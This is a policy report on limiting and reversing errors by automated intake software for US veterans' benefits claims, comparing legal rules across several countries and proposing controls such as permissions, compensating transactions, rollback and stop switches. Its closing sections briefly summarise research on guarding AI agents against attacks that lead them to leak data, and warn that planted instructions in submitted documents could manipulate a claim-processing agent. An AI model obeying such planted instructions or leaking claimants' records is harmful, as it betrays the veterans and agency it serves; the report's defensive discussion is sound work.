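A grant-or-refer rule protects claimants from the worst mistake, a refusal by software, while letting easy cases through quickly. But a wrong approval can also hurt the claimant. The errors VA OIG found in automatically granted claims included wrong effective dates and missing extra payments for survivors who need a caregiver. The Medicaid regulation addresses this problem by treating approval of less than was requested as a refusal. That works when a doctor requests twelve sessions of physiotherapy and the insurer offers six, but it works less well for VA benefits,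 because claimants seldom name an amount and the software usually has nothing to compare its decision with.

### What a decision letter must contain

Section 5104 of title 38, the US code's volume on veterans' benefits, plainly does bind VA. It requires VA to notify claimants of decisions, and VA OIG sets out what a proper notice has to include:

- the issues decided
- a summary of the evidence considered and of the relevant law
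- any findings in the claimant's favour
- for a refusal, the requirements that the claimant did not meet
- how to get the evidence VA used
- where relevant, what it would take to establish service connection or reach the next higher level of compensation

To protect claimants, the law makes findings in their favour hard to reverse. If VA finds that a veteran's death resulted from service, for example, later VA decision-makers must accept that finding unless it was a clear and unmistakable error.

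The inspector general and VBA disagree about how much the section requires. VA OIG objected that automated letters typically referred survivors to a generic attachment about the legal criteria instead of listing the findings in their own case. VBA answered that the law sets no minimum number of favourable findings and doesn't specify whether they must appear in the decision or in the letter. VBA may be right, but the attachment still doesn't meet the requirement, because it gives every survivor the same list of criteria and no findings about their own case.

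Nothing on the list requires VA to mention that software made the decision. The same requirements apply whether a clerk wrote the letter or no human saw it.

VBA's procedures manual adds that staff must identify each piece of evidence by form and by the date VA received it. For the veteran whose March application carries a June date, that line of the letter would be the best chance of spotting the error within the year. But the manual is weak protection for claimants because VBA can rewrite it. In March 2025, inspectors pointed out that automated decisions lacked the full written explanations the manual required, and VA removed the requirement for all survivors' claims that same month. The inspectors accepted that short explanations are often enough, and staff in the field were already using them.

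### The White House test for high-impact AI

The main federal rule on government AI is memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises agency budgets and management, issued it on 3 April 2025. As its title suggests, the memo puts faster adoption ahead of governance. In the White House's announcement (2025), a federal technology official blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy" for slow adoption. Even so, the memo kept much of the earlier administration's structure. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that it merged the older "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" categories into one, called high-impact AI.

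Under the memo, AI is high-impact, with or without human oversight, when its output serves as a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on things such as civil rights, safety, or access to critical government services. The memo doesn't define "principal basis," but "principal" presumably means main rather than sole.

An agency that uses high-impact AI must follow seven minimum practices. It must test the system before deployment in conditions that resemble real use. It must write an impact assessment, have the assessment reviewed by someone in the agency who didn't work on the system, and have a named person sign to accept the remaining risk. It must monitor the system after deployment, train the operators, and consult users and the public where appropriate. It must provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe that minimises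 the risk of significant harm. It must give affected people access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal.

The last two practices, the fail-safe and the appeal, come closest to the principle in this report's title, but both are loosely worded. The fail-safe applies "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices", and the appeal "when appropriate". An agency may adapt an existing appeals process. None of the practices forbids end-to-end automation or requires the agency to check whether it could undo an error. An agency could let software decide a claim, pay it and write the letter, and still comply fully with the memo.

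An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system if following it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must make that decision personally, report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and confirm it every year. Small, short pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them and the agency applies the practices where it can.

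Agencies had 365 days to document the practices, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) confirms the deadline of 3 April 2026. An agency must safely stop using any high-impact AI that doesn't comply. But the agency itself decides whether it has complied, and the memo is a White House instruction to agencies, not a law that gives claimants rights, so a claimant would probably need to bring a case under some other law.

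### Would a claim-creation tool count?

OMB's memo excludes robotic process automation and systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules" from its definition of AI. A rule that opens a profile for anyone born after a certain date is therefore not AI. But the memo covers any function that "implements or is reliant on AI", and a trained model that reads a form is AI. If the rule acts on a birth date that such a model extracted from a scan, the function relies on AI and the memo probably covers it.

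This exclusion leaves a large gap. The sweep that closed VA appeals and the averaging in Robodebt both followed fixed rules, so neither would have counted as AI under the memo or needed an impact assessment, however much harm it did. OMB had reasons to exclude fixed rules, since a definition that covered all of them would include much of the government's software. But although people can read and check a fixed rule, they will do so only if someone requires it.

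The next question is whether the output is a principal basis for something that matters. The memo lists uses that are presumed to be high-impact. One entry is the "ability to apply for, or adjudication of, requests for critical federal services", including benefits. The words "ability to apply for" cover the stage before the decision, when an application becomes a claim. The same entry covers fraud detection, so a US counterpart of DWP's case-selection model would be presumed high-impact.

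A presumption applies only if the AI is a principal basis in the first place, and that varies from one step to the next. A reasonable reading gives these results for VA's kind of intake:

| Step at intake | Is it AI under the memo? | Is the output a principal basis for something significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a scan into text | Yes, if a trained model does it | Only through later steps that use the text |
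| Opening a new profile under a fixed rule | No, unless the rule relies on data that a model extracted | Often, because the profile determines where the evidence goes |
| Recording the date of receipt | Only if a model reads or selects the date | Yes, if the rating specialist takes the date from the record unchecked |
| Listing and categorising the conditions claimed | Yes | Yes, because VA may never decide a condition that the software leaves out |
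| Choosing a regional office | Depends on the method | Probably not, unless the choice causes long delays |

VA could fairly reply that a specialist has the original form in the file and can compare it with the record. If the specialist does this, the form is the principal basis and the software's list is a convenience. But a specialist who works from the list is using it as the principal basis, regardless of the job description. An agency therefore has to find out how its specialists work before it classifies the tool.

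The memo's discussion of risk also includes cases where nobody notices that a decision was made, such as when an AI application "silently declines to take an action". In claim creation, an example is an extracted list with one condition missing.

Earlier federal guidance to the states distinguished more sharply between automation that affects people's rights and automation that doesn't. Under the previous administration, the Department of Health and Human Services, which funds benefits that states administer, published a plan for their use of AI. In it, HHS (2024) presumed that AI affected people's rights if it checked application inputs for accuracy and completeness, or sorted cases before assigning them to caseworkers. The plan considered plain transcription of paper forms unlikely to affect rights. VA's mail software does both kinds of work, since it reads the page and then determines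 what the page requires. The plan was never mandatory, and it relied on an OMB memo that M-25-21 has since replaced. It also encouraged states to apply the same precautions to automated systems without AI, which would have covered fixed rules like the sweep.

### Presumed high-impact, but not high-impact

An agency can rebut the presumption that a tool on OMB's list is high-impact. An official who concludes that the tool's output isn't a principal basis for anything significant sends written reasons to the chief AI officer. The agency then lists the tool in its AI inventory as "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact", and the seven practices no longer apply to it.

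The category is sensible in itself, because a list broad enough to cover dangerous tools will also cover harmless ones, such as a program that straightens scanned pages of benefit applications. Without a way to exempt them, agencies would spend time writing impact assessments for harmless tools.

But it is easier for an agency to determine that a tool isn't high-impact than to get a waiver for one that is. The chief AI officer must grant a waiver personally and renew it every year. An "appropriate agency official" can determine that a tool isn't high-impact, and OMB sees the paperwork only if it asks. The chief AI officer may reopen the question at any time but doesn't have to. An agency that finds the required practices burdensome therefore has an incentive to decide that its tool isn't high-impact.

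Public disclosure is supposed to balance this, so M-25-21 requires agencies to publish a summary of each determination and each waiver, with the justification. However, OMB's reporting guidance sets a publication deadline only for waivers and has no instructions for summaries of determinations. Agencies also answer OMB's inventory questions about fail-safes and appeals only for deployed systems they have classed as high-impact. A reader of the inventory can see that an official rebutted the presumption for a tool, but may not learn why, or whether anyone can appeal what the tool does.

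The guidance lets agencies report some widely used commercial AI collectively, including tools for "prioritizing and categorizing incoming emails". Applicants may send VA their forms by email. An agency that bought an ordinary product to sort such messages could report it this way, without a separate entry, unless somebody recognised it as high-impact.

### Canada grades the harm

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board first issued in 2019, is the only one of these rules to grade systems partly by reversibility. It applies to federal software that assists or replaces an official's judgement in decisions about clients, so it covers a system even when a person makes the final decision.

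Before using such a system, a department fills in a published questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four levels. The likely effects range from minor, brief and reversible at the lowest level to very serious, permanent and irreversible at the highest. The safeguards increase with the level. Software may decide without direct human involvement at the lower two levels, but at the upper two, people must intervene at specific points and a human must make the final decision.

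This is close to the principle, and it improves on a simple yes or no by directing effort where the damage would be worst. But the level depends on a total score. Reversibility is only one of many answers in the questionnaire, and good safeguards elsewhere can reduce the score. A system with hard-to-reverse effects can therefore get a lower level than expected if it does well on everything else. Under the principle, an irreversible effect is enough to rule out letting the system act alone.

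The directive also grades a system before it goes into use, but an error made at claim creation can become harder to reverse over time. An official could in good faith rate a wrong date of receipt as "reversible" because the entry can be corrected, even though the effect on a veteran who notices the error too late cannot be reversed.

### Europe lets software decide, on conditions

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits some automated decisions by default. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as refusing a pension clearly does. The most important exception for benefits agencies allows such decisions where EU or national law authorises them and protects the person's rights. Decisions that use health data face further limits.

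Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. If an official makes the final decision, an agency can argue that the article doesn't apply, even if the official did little more than press a button. The EU's Court of Justice weakened this argument in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to do business with someone. By the same reasoning, software that prepares a benefits decision may count as making it. But a credit score is a prediction about a person, and the ruling would have to be read broadly to cover a date or a list of medical conditions.

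Germany has used the exception broadly. Section 31a of the tenth book of its Social Code allows an authority to issue a social-benefit decision entirely by automatic means if there is no reason for an official to deal with the individual case. The authority must still consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automatic procedure would miss. German tax returns show how this can work. If a taxpayer writes in the free-text box, the return is taken out of fully automatic processing.

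Germany's general rule for other public authorities is stricter, requiring specific legal permission and excluding decisions that involve discretion or judgement. The social-benefit rule has no such exclusion, so it relies on someone recognising which cases need an official. That suits routine adjustments, but it is much harder to apply to disability ratings, where reasonable people may disagree about the same knee.

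Amendments to Finland's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since May 2023, allow an authority to decide a matter automatically only if nothing in it needs case-by-case assessment. Officials must write the processing rules in advance, which in practice excludes a model that has learned its own criteria from past cases. To automate a decision, the authority must generally also let the person affected request a free reconsideration by a human, except when the decision gives them everything they asked for. The authority must also tell people that the decision was automatic, which VA doesn't have to do.

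The Finnish condition is attractive because an agency must set up a way to review decisions before it can automate them. But Robodebt had appeals too, and a right to review doesn't help people who never open the letter or don't understand it.

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU and rewrote it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, which at least means that an official can't make it a human decision just by pressing a button. The act allows most solely automated decisions if the organisation tells the person about them and lets the person comment, get a human to intervene and contest the result. It keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, including health data, so software could take on more of the decisions about income or rent than about disability.

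### The EU AI Act and its exemption for preparatory work

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems rather than individual decisions. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" them. After Robodebt, it is good that the list covers reclaiming, but the act's definition of AI, like OMB's, leaves out software that only follows rules written by people.

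Under the EU AI Act, high-risk systems must keep logs, meet standards of accuracy and data quality, and let the humans who oversee them "disregard, override or reverse" an output. Public authorities that use these systems must assess the effect on fundamental rights. A person harmed by a decision based on such a system can ask for an explanation of its role. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, European benefits claimants must rely mainly on the GDPR and national law.

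Reversing an output, moreover, is reversibility only in the weakest sense, since it doesn't put the claimant back where they were.

For claim creation, the most important part of the act is an exemption. A system on the high-risk list is not treated as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, which includes not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. A system can qualify in several ways, such as by performing a "narrow procedural task" or a task that only prepares for an assessment. The recitals, which explain how to read the act, give examples that closely match what VA's mail software does: turning unstructured data into structured data, classifying incoming documents, and detecting duplicate applications.

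The exemption may not cover intake software, because a missing condition or a wrong date can materially influence an outcome. It also never applies to a system that profiles people by automatically evaluating aspects of their lives, such as health or finances. Marking a claimant as high-risk and moving them up the queue might count as profiling, but copying an address would not. The company or authority that supplies the system decides for itself whether the exemption applies, and it must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. Most suppliers of intake software will probably conclude that they are exempt, because the recitals give document classification as an example of a harmless use.

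### One missing condition under every rule

A veteran claims for knee, back and tinnitus, but the record created by software omits the tinnitus. An official carefully decides the two listed conditions, and nobody decides the third. This error is a good test of these rules, and the table applies it hypothetically to each country's benefits system.

| Rule | What brings it into play | What it misses here |
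|---|---|---|
| PACT Act, section 701(b) | Automated claims analysis or determination | An employee decided the claim, so the process wasn't end-to-end |
| 38 U.S.C. 5104 | A decision by VA | The letter correctly covers the two conditions VA decided |
| Medicaid's rule on refusals | A denial, or less than the patient requested | Nobody proposed a refusal for an expert to review |
| M-25-21 | AI that is a principal basis for a significant decision or action | Everything, if an official decides that the tool isn't high-impact |
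| Canada's directive | Software that assists or replaces judgement | The error looks reversible when the department grades the system |
| Germany and Finland | A decision issued automatically | An official issued the decision, so the special protections don't apply |
| GDPR and UK law | A significant decision with no (meaningful) human involvement | An omission may not count as a decision |
| EU AI Act | AI that evaluates eligibility or changes benefits | The supplier may treat the tool as preparatory and exempt |

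A small change in wording also affects VA. The 2022 House bill said that automation of "any claims process or determination" should not be end-to-end, and opening a claim is surely part of a claims process. The enacted version refers to a "claims analysis or determination process". A tool that opens claims from the mail without human help would have been hard to reconcile with the House wording, but it fits fairly easily within the enacted wording. Congress may only have meant to tidy the sentence.

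A human decided the knee and back claims, but the software alone determined that nobody would consider the tinnitus. Under the EU's GDPR, that omission is arguably the only fully automated outcome in the case. A claimant could argue that it had the same effect as a refusal and that Article 22 should cover it. The GDPR also lets people ask an organisation to correct inaccurate personal data and complete incomplete data. These rights would probably help more, since they fit a faulty record better than a right about decisions does, but claimants would first have to know that the record is faulty.

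Proper testing under M-25-21 comes closest to catching the error before deployment, because it would show how often the software misses a condition. The testing requirement depends on VA accepting that the tool is high-impact. The EU's accuracy requirements could also help catch the error early once they apply.

The *Modernizing All Veterans and Survivors Claims Processing Act*, a pending US bill that the House has passed, would have VA expand its use of certain automation tools. According to a summary by the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs, VA would also have to work out how to ensure that documents are correctly labelled when they enter its claims system, including when AI applies the labels automatically. A mislabelled document can hide a claim or the evidence for it, so intake is the right stage to regulate. As with section 701(b), though, Congress would require only a plan from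 VA.

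## How are the limits built into a system?

An agency can limit its own intake software without a new law. It can list every action the software might take and decide, for each one, whether the software may act alone, how staff would undo the action, how long they would have to undo it, and who must approve it. Engineers can then build these decisions into the system, so that the limits still apply when staff are too busy to think about them.

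### An illustrative specification

The table does this for a disability benefit like VA's. It is an illustration, not any agency's policy. The one-year review period comes from US law, while the two-day hold on examinations is invented.

| Action | What the software may do | How to undo it | Deadline for undoing it fully | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a claim | Act alone | Void the record and move the papers to the right folder | Before the decision | Nobody in advance, but a claims processor can void it |
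| Set the date of receipt | Propose a date | Correct it and redo whatever used it | Before the decision, or by a review within a year of the notice | An official who has compared it with the page |
| List the conditions claimed | Propose a list and show it to the claimant | Add the missing condition with its original date | Before the decision | An official who has compared it with the page |
| Merge duplicate claims | Link the records and leave both open | Remove the link | Before the decision | A claims processor, who keeps each condition's own date |
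| Order an examination | Place an order that takes effect after two working days | Cancel it and tell the veteran | Before the veteran travels | Nobody for a first examination, a claims processor for a repeat |
| Send a letter | Send a fixed template to a confirmed address | Send a correction, since nothing recalls the letter | Before it leaves | A claims processor for any other letter |
| Close a claim | Recommend closure | Reopen it with its original date | Before the closure takes effect | A claims processor, after warning the claimant |
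| Change bank details | Flag a suspicious request | Restore the old account | Before the next payment | An official who has reached the claimant through contact details already on file, then a second official |
| Start a payment | Prepare a draft calculation | Correct or cancel it | Before the first payment leaves | A rating specialist decides and another official authorises |
| Stop or reduce a payment | Refer the case | Restore the payment with arrears | Before the next payment is due | An official decides after hearing from the claimant, and another authorises |

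Some rows are stricter than VA's practice. VA's software can already order an examination within a day of claim creation, and a two-day hold would cancel much of the time saved. An agency could reasonably drop the hold if few of its automatic orders turned out to be unnecessary.

VA also has an application that automatically merges newly opened disability claims into pending ones, according to its developer page *VRO Services, Points of Contact, and Issue Escalation Paths*. Merging can spare a veteran two parallel cases, but each condition has to keep its own date. If a back claim from June takes on the March date of a pending knee claim, VA may overpay. If the knee claim takes on the June date instead, the veteran loses three months of payments.

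Sending the letter is the hardest action to undo, although it looks routine and Gatti's slides list it among the intake software's tasks. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts AI agents' actions into five classes by how fully they can be undone. It puts any intended delivery of content to outsiders in the most restrictive class, even if the sender can delete the stored message, because people may already have read it. A letter that carries one veteran's diagnosis to another veteran's address belongs in that class too.

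VA has described several of these controls in operation: staff complete drafts, separate employees rate and authorise claims, automation either grants survivors' claims or refers them, and unsuitable claims go to people. This report treats payment permissions for software, confidence thresholds, batch rollback and stop switches as proposals based on ordinary engineering practice.

### Stopping an error before it takes effect

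A draft record holds the software's output without giving it any effect, as VA's pre-filled toxic-exposure memos do. A draft claim would hold the claimant's identity, the date and the conditions until an official confirmed them. But a draft could sit unapproved, so to protect the veteran's back pay, the system has to set the date of receipt when the packet arrives, regardless of when an official approves the claim.

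Drafts also fail as a safeguard if other software treats them as final. *MemTX* (2026), a design for the memory of AI agents, blocks irreversible actions while the findings behind them are still tentative. In its example, an agent can't issue a refund until it has committed its finding that the customer is eligible. But the agent can commit the finding itself, so the block enforces the order of the steps without ensuring that the finding is correct. A benefits agency would have to allow only an official to commit the finding.

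Permissions determine which functions an account can use. An agency can give its intake software an account without access to payments or bank details, and set the payment system to reject requests from that account. This is much stronger than instructing the software not to pay anyone, because it doesn't depend on the software following the instruction. Robotic process automation needs particular care because it may have all of a clerk's permissions if it runs under the clerk's account. Even a well-restricted account can affect payments indirectly if it can enter a date of receipt or add a dependant.

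VA's model for spotting fraudulent changes to bank details shows why it is often better to let a model refer cases to an investigator than to let it block payments. According to Thomas, VA says that one or two in every 1,000 such changes are fraudulent. Suppose two of 1,000 changes are fraudulent, and a model catches both but wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It would flag about 12 changes, 10 of them honest. A model that could block payments would hold up ten veterans' money to stop two thefts, whereas an investigator could first check which changes were fraudulent.

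Agencies had different people make decisions and authorise them long before they had AI. At VA, one employee rates a claim and another authorises the award. This separation helps catch a wrong date of receipt only if the second employee checks the source. If both read the date from the same record, the second signature is not an independent check. The authorising screen could show the stamped page beside the date, but a busy official might not look at it.

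The grant-or-refer rule bars the software from refusing claims. A VA official told lawmakers that automation "will not deny a claim", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims*. The rule does not stop the software from approving claims too easily. Task & Purpose describes a family who applied for survivors' benefits after a veteran died of heart disease in 2023. VA's system approved $22,692 two days later, and the inspector general found that the approval was wrong. In what appears to be the same case, WHQR (2026) reports that the system attributed the death to military service without checking for the required medical evidence. Once the money is paid, VA must absorb the loss or ask a bereaved family to repay it.

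Software can also block a claim before it is filed. Service members can apply for disability compensation shortly before they leave the military, through the Benefits Delivery at Discharge programme. Under the *Digital BDD 60 Day Soft Launch Interim Guidance* (2026), the online platform doesn't allow a submission from anyone with 181 or more days left on active duty. If fewer than 90 days remain, the platform accepts the claim but labels it as outside the programme. Someone who applies too early can apply again later, so the block is probably harmless when the discharge date is entered correctly. But if the applicant mistypes the year, the platform can reject a valid application. Accepting the form and referring it to a person would be safer.

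Confidence thresholds are supposed to send doubtful cases to people. Many models score each output on how likely it is to be correct, and the system lets high-scoring outputs through. The threshold mentioned in Gatti's slides concerns whether the file contains enough medical evidence, not whether the model read a page correctly.

Even highly accurate software can produce many faulty records. If a claim record has ten fields and the software gets each one right 99% of the time, the chance that all ten are right is 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 90%, assuming the errors are independent. About one record in ten would then contain an error. An agency could set stricter thresholds for the fields that matter most, such as identity and date. But a threshold can't catch a condition that the software missed, because there is no output to score. Comparing the number of filled-in lines on the form with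 the number of conditions extracted would catch some of these omissions.

The rules that decide which cases software may handle can fail in a similar way. Waghmare and Sufi recommend that any rule relaxing a limit describe a narrow, known form of request rather than rely on the absence of an obviously dangerous word. VA's decision-support tool uses both approaches. It requires service treatment records, and it screens out claims containing words such as "tort". A claim that describes the same matter in different words could get past the word screen.

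### Keeping what a challenge needs

Lyons and colleagues summarise Almada's proposal for "contestability by design". While building a system, designers would work with the people it will affect to prepare for challenges to its decisions, so that appeals aren't the only way to correct the system. The finished system would notify people of a decision and give them a way to contest it.

For claim creation, the first requirement is to keep the original page and every later version of the record. A correction should add a version that shows who changed what and why, and leave the old version readable. A veteran needs the original page to show that the software misread it, and the saved versions are the only way to tell which date the rating specialist saw.

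*Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) proposes a more formal method. An organisation's lawyers and developers identify the laws that apply to a system and turn them into rules that a computer can check. Users and regulators should be able to object to those rules before anyone relies on them. For a benefits agency, one rule might be that the date of receipt must match the earliest arrival date on any page of the application. When a claimant contests the date, a program checks the record against the rule, using the inputs and software version from the day of the original action.

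This works much better for dates, where the law is fairly clear, than for judgements about how badly a knee disables someone. Aler Tubella and colleagues suggest that organisations may prefer to check only contested decisions, because checking everything takes time and computing power. That is a poor choice for claim creation, because checking a date takes little of either and most claimants won't know that there is anything to contest.

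Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Somebody must have recorded that state in full, the person undoing the action must already have the authority to write it back, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed version. A log can meet the first condition without meeting the other two, so keeping a good one doesn't by itself make an action reversible.

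If the software files one veteran's medical papers in another's folder, a complete history also preserves that mistake, so the agency has to restrict who can open old versions. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) suggests basing access on a person's role and retention periods on the type of action. It also proposes giving each action an identifier that the affected person can quote in a dispute. If the agency's letter included this identifier, a veteran could ask about a particular entry without understanding the agency's systems.

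### Undoing a step that later steps relied on

Database engineers have handled a version of this problem for decades with transactions, which group several changes so that either all of them take effect or none does. This is practical for changes that take a fraction of a second, because the database can make other users wait, but an agency can't lock a veteran's file for the months that a claim takes.

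*POLAR* (2026), a paper on preventing risky actions by AI agents, credits Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) with the usual solution, the saga. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains that a saga breaks one long transaction into smaller ones and gives each a compensating action that can undo its effects. If the process fails partway, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps, normally starting with the latest. For a claim opened in the wrong veteran's name, the system might send a correction letter, cancel the examination, remove the medical search results and void the claim.

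Restoring a backup can destroy other people's work. Suppose the software creates a faulty record on Monday, the veteran uploads a doctor's report on Wednesday, and staff restore Sunday's copy on Friday. The restore removes both the error and the doctor's report. Waghmare and Sufi also found, in small tests on artificial text files, that restoring a saved copy erased later changes by somebody else. A method that merged the two versions kept both sets of changes when they were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping edits unresolved.

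Compensation is meant to avoid such losses. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, a 1990 database paper, describes undoing a transaction by its meaning while leaving intact the later transactions that read its data. The result must be consistent, but it may differ from what would have happened without the original transaction. For benefits, leaving later work intact is only sometimes right. Correcting a date should leave the doctor's report alone, but it must change a payment calculation that used the wrong date. The system therefore needs a record of which steps used which entries. *SagaLLM* (2025), a design for groups of AI agents, records these dependencies along with each step's inputs and outputs.

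Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern*, a guide for software developers, warns that how to undo a step depends on the application, so engineers have to work it out for each kind of step. It also advises making the steps safe to repeat, in case the undo process itself fails partway. Running "Set the date to 10 March" again gives the same result, but a system that retries "Pay $1,000 in arrears" after a network failure may pay the veteran twice.

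### One misread form

Suppose a paper application for knee trouble, back trouble and "ringing in both ears" reaches the mailroom on 10 March, but nobody scans it until 14 April. The software reads the stamp as 10 April and files the ringing under hearing loss. Both outputs score above the threshold, and the date is not in the future, so neither check catches anything. With the proposed controls in place, the case might go like this:

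1. **14 April:** The software opens a draft claim containing both errors. The system stores the page image, the software's readings and the model version. The software then searches the medical records for hearing loss and places an examination order, which takes effect two working days later.
2. **15 April:** The veteran is sent a letter with a reference number, the date of receipt, and each condition in the veteran's own words beside the category the software chose.
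3. **22 April:** The veteran calls, quotes the number and says that the problem is tinnitus. A claims processor opens the scanned page to check and notices the March stamp as well.
4. **The same day:** The processor corrects both entries. The system lists the steps that used the old ones, which are the search, the examination order and the letter. The search runs again for tinnitus, and the processor amends the order before the veteran travels. The evidence about the knee and back stays where it is.
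5. **23 April:** A second letter explains that the agency recorded the wrong date and category, shows the old and new entries, gives the new examination details and tells the veteran how to object.

If the veteran hadn't called, the official who approved the draft would still have had to compare it with the page. If that check had also failed, payments would have started on 1 May instead of 1 April. The veteran would then have had a year from the decision notice to use the ordinary routes for recovering the missing month's payment.

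The first letter provides much of the protection here and costs little. It must show the veteran's own words, because a veteran who reported ringing ears and sees only "hearing loss" may assume that this is the official term.

### When one faulty rule affects thousands of claims

The processor has corrected one form, but the same model may have misread other stamps from that mailroom. Each record includes the model version, so staff can list every claim whose date came from that version. The list could be long. MeriTalk reported that the inspector general estimated that 10,300 of 12,500 automated claims for death benefits, such as burial expenses, contained an error. Those errors may have different causes, but correcting that many claims one at a time would take staff a long time.

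A batch rollback would begin by switching off the faulty rule and saving the current state of every affected claim. Engineers would then run the corrected rule on a small sample and have staff compare the results with the original pages, since a hurried repair can introduce a second error. After that, the claims need different treatment:

- **Still in draft, with no later work:** The system can correct the entry in bulk.
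- **Still undecided, with later work:** The system can correct the entry if nothing else has changed it, and staff resolve any conflicts.
- **Decided, and the claimant is owed more:** An official confirms the new decision, and a second official authorises the arrears.
- **Decided, and the claimant received too much:** An official reviews the case and hears from the claimant before anyone reduces or recovers a payment.

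For the last group, a technical repair could become another Robodebt. A rollback that automatically demanded money from thousands of people would itself be a financial action, even if the new rule was sound. Staff need to review these cases, but their review doesn't guarantee a correct result. VA OIG's *Review of VBA's Processing of Adverse Actions for Service-Connected Disability Compensation* (2026) estimated that claims processors made at least one error in about 9,300 of 27,100 cases involving reductions in 2024 (34%).

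A list of affected claims also doesn't show which ones are wrong. VA could identify the appeals its automatic sweep had closed, but the evidence that a veteran had sent the form on time was somewhere in the scanned file. Reopening every closed appeal would have been quick but would have revived many that claimants had really dropped, so staff have to read the files. If the sweep had stored a link to the form it was supposed to look for, or recorded that nobody had searched for one, software could have done much of the sorting.

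### The stop switch and the manual fallback

A stop switch lets staff turn off one function, such as merging claims, without shutting down the whole mailroom. Any supervisor should be able to use it, but only a senior official who has seen evidence of the repair should be able to restart the function. The switch also has to cover scheduled jobs. VA's appeals sweep ran on the first day of each month, so stopping new intake would not have stopped it.

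Staff have to do by hand whatever the switch turns off. At VA's 2025 rate of about 25,000 packets a day, a complete stop would leave as many packets for manual processing in less than three days as VBA staff reviewed by hand in the whole year, although contractors would handle some of them. During a stop, the system should at least keep receiving, dating and storing the mail, so that no one loses their effective date because of the delay.

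Caseflow, VA's appeals software, has to keep its records consistent with VBMS, and it has a small fallback for when that fails. According to Caseflow's developer page *End Product Sync*, a record that fails to synchronise in three separate batches goes into a table for staff to check by hand. This stops the software from retrying forever, but it depends on somebody regularly working through the table, which is easy to neglect when everything else seems to be running normally.

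### When an AI agent chooses the steps

The saga depends on engineers knowing the possible steps in advance and writing a way to undo each one. An AI agent chooses its own sequence of steps, so it may handle two similar applications differently. But it can act only through the functions that engineers connect to it, usually called tools. An agency can therefore check each tool call against a table of permissions, whatever sequence the agent chooses. VA plans to use an AI agent called AICES to index medical evidence, and the table would determine whether AICES could order or cancel an examination.

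Waghmare and Sufi, who work at a small company lab, tried this approach on a large scale. They labelled 536 tools by reversibility, from those that change nothing to those whose effects nobody can undo. A tool without a label sensibly goes into the most restrictive class. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the labels with AI assistance, his ratings matched 75 and were more restrictive for 67. One co-author's review can't establish which ratings are right, but it suggests that people easily overestimate what they can undo. A benefits agency would want experienced claims staff to rate its tools, since they know what happens to a veteran after an entry changes.

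Checking each call separately can miss a harmful sequence. An agent may be allowed to read a medical file and to write to a clinic, but if it does both, it may disclose something it shouldn't. Waghmare and Sufi tested a guard that becomes stricter about outgoing actions once the agent has read data. They applied it to recordings of earlier agent runs, including 29 successful attacks that they could trace to a particular action. The guard would have asked for approval before all 29, compared with 18 for a simpler check that distinguished only between reading and writing. In 1,209 harmless runs, the simpler check would have made 1,895 approval requests, and the guard nine more.

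The added overhead is small, but the benefit is less certain. All 11 additional catches came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak, and every run used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The researchers replayed recordings, so they couldn't see what an agent would have done after a refusal or whether a person would have refused.

Researchers have built better tools for undoing an agent's actions in its own workspace than in the outside world. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's accumulated information, which a system can always cut back to an earlier point, from its effects on the world, which a system can reverse only in part. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's information and software environment together, and keeps a memory of the failed attempt so that the agent can try something else. That would be useful while an agent prepares a draft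 claim, but it can't take back a letter that a veteran has already received.

An agency needs compensating actions for outside effects. *Robust Agent Compensation* objects that SagaLLM relies on a language model to find the compensating operation and the information it needs, and the model can get either one wrong. The paper promotes a rival method, but the objection is sound. An agent that has just misread a date shouldn't also invent the procedure for correcting it. Instead, staff and engineers can write and test the compensating actions beforehand, and the agent can request one.

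Some actions will have no adequate compensating step. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) would require explicit authorisation for these. It also notes that when several agents work at once, undoing one agent's action may disrupt another's, a problem that remains open. If one agent merges two claims and a second orders an examination for the merged claim, separating the claims leaves an order that belongs to neither. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it, which would at least show staff where the order came from. Only 27 of the 435 works the survey covers provide any way to roll back, so an agency can't assume that a product it buys will have one.

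The Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays US retirement and disability benefits, is more optimistic about agents. Its chief AI officer, Brian Peltier, said in June 2026 that agentic AI was ready for agencies to use if they governed and tested it properly. MeriTalk quotes him as calling it "nondeterministic", meaning the same input can lead to different behaviour. He recommended testing from the beginning and sampling the system's work after launch, partly to catch outsiders trying to manipulate a public-facing system with planted instructions. A claim-creation agent would face that risk constantly, because anyone can send it a document.

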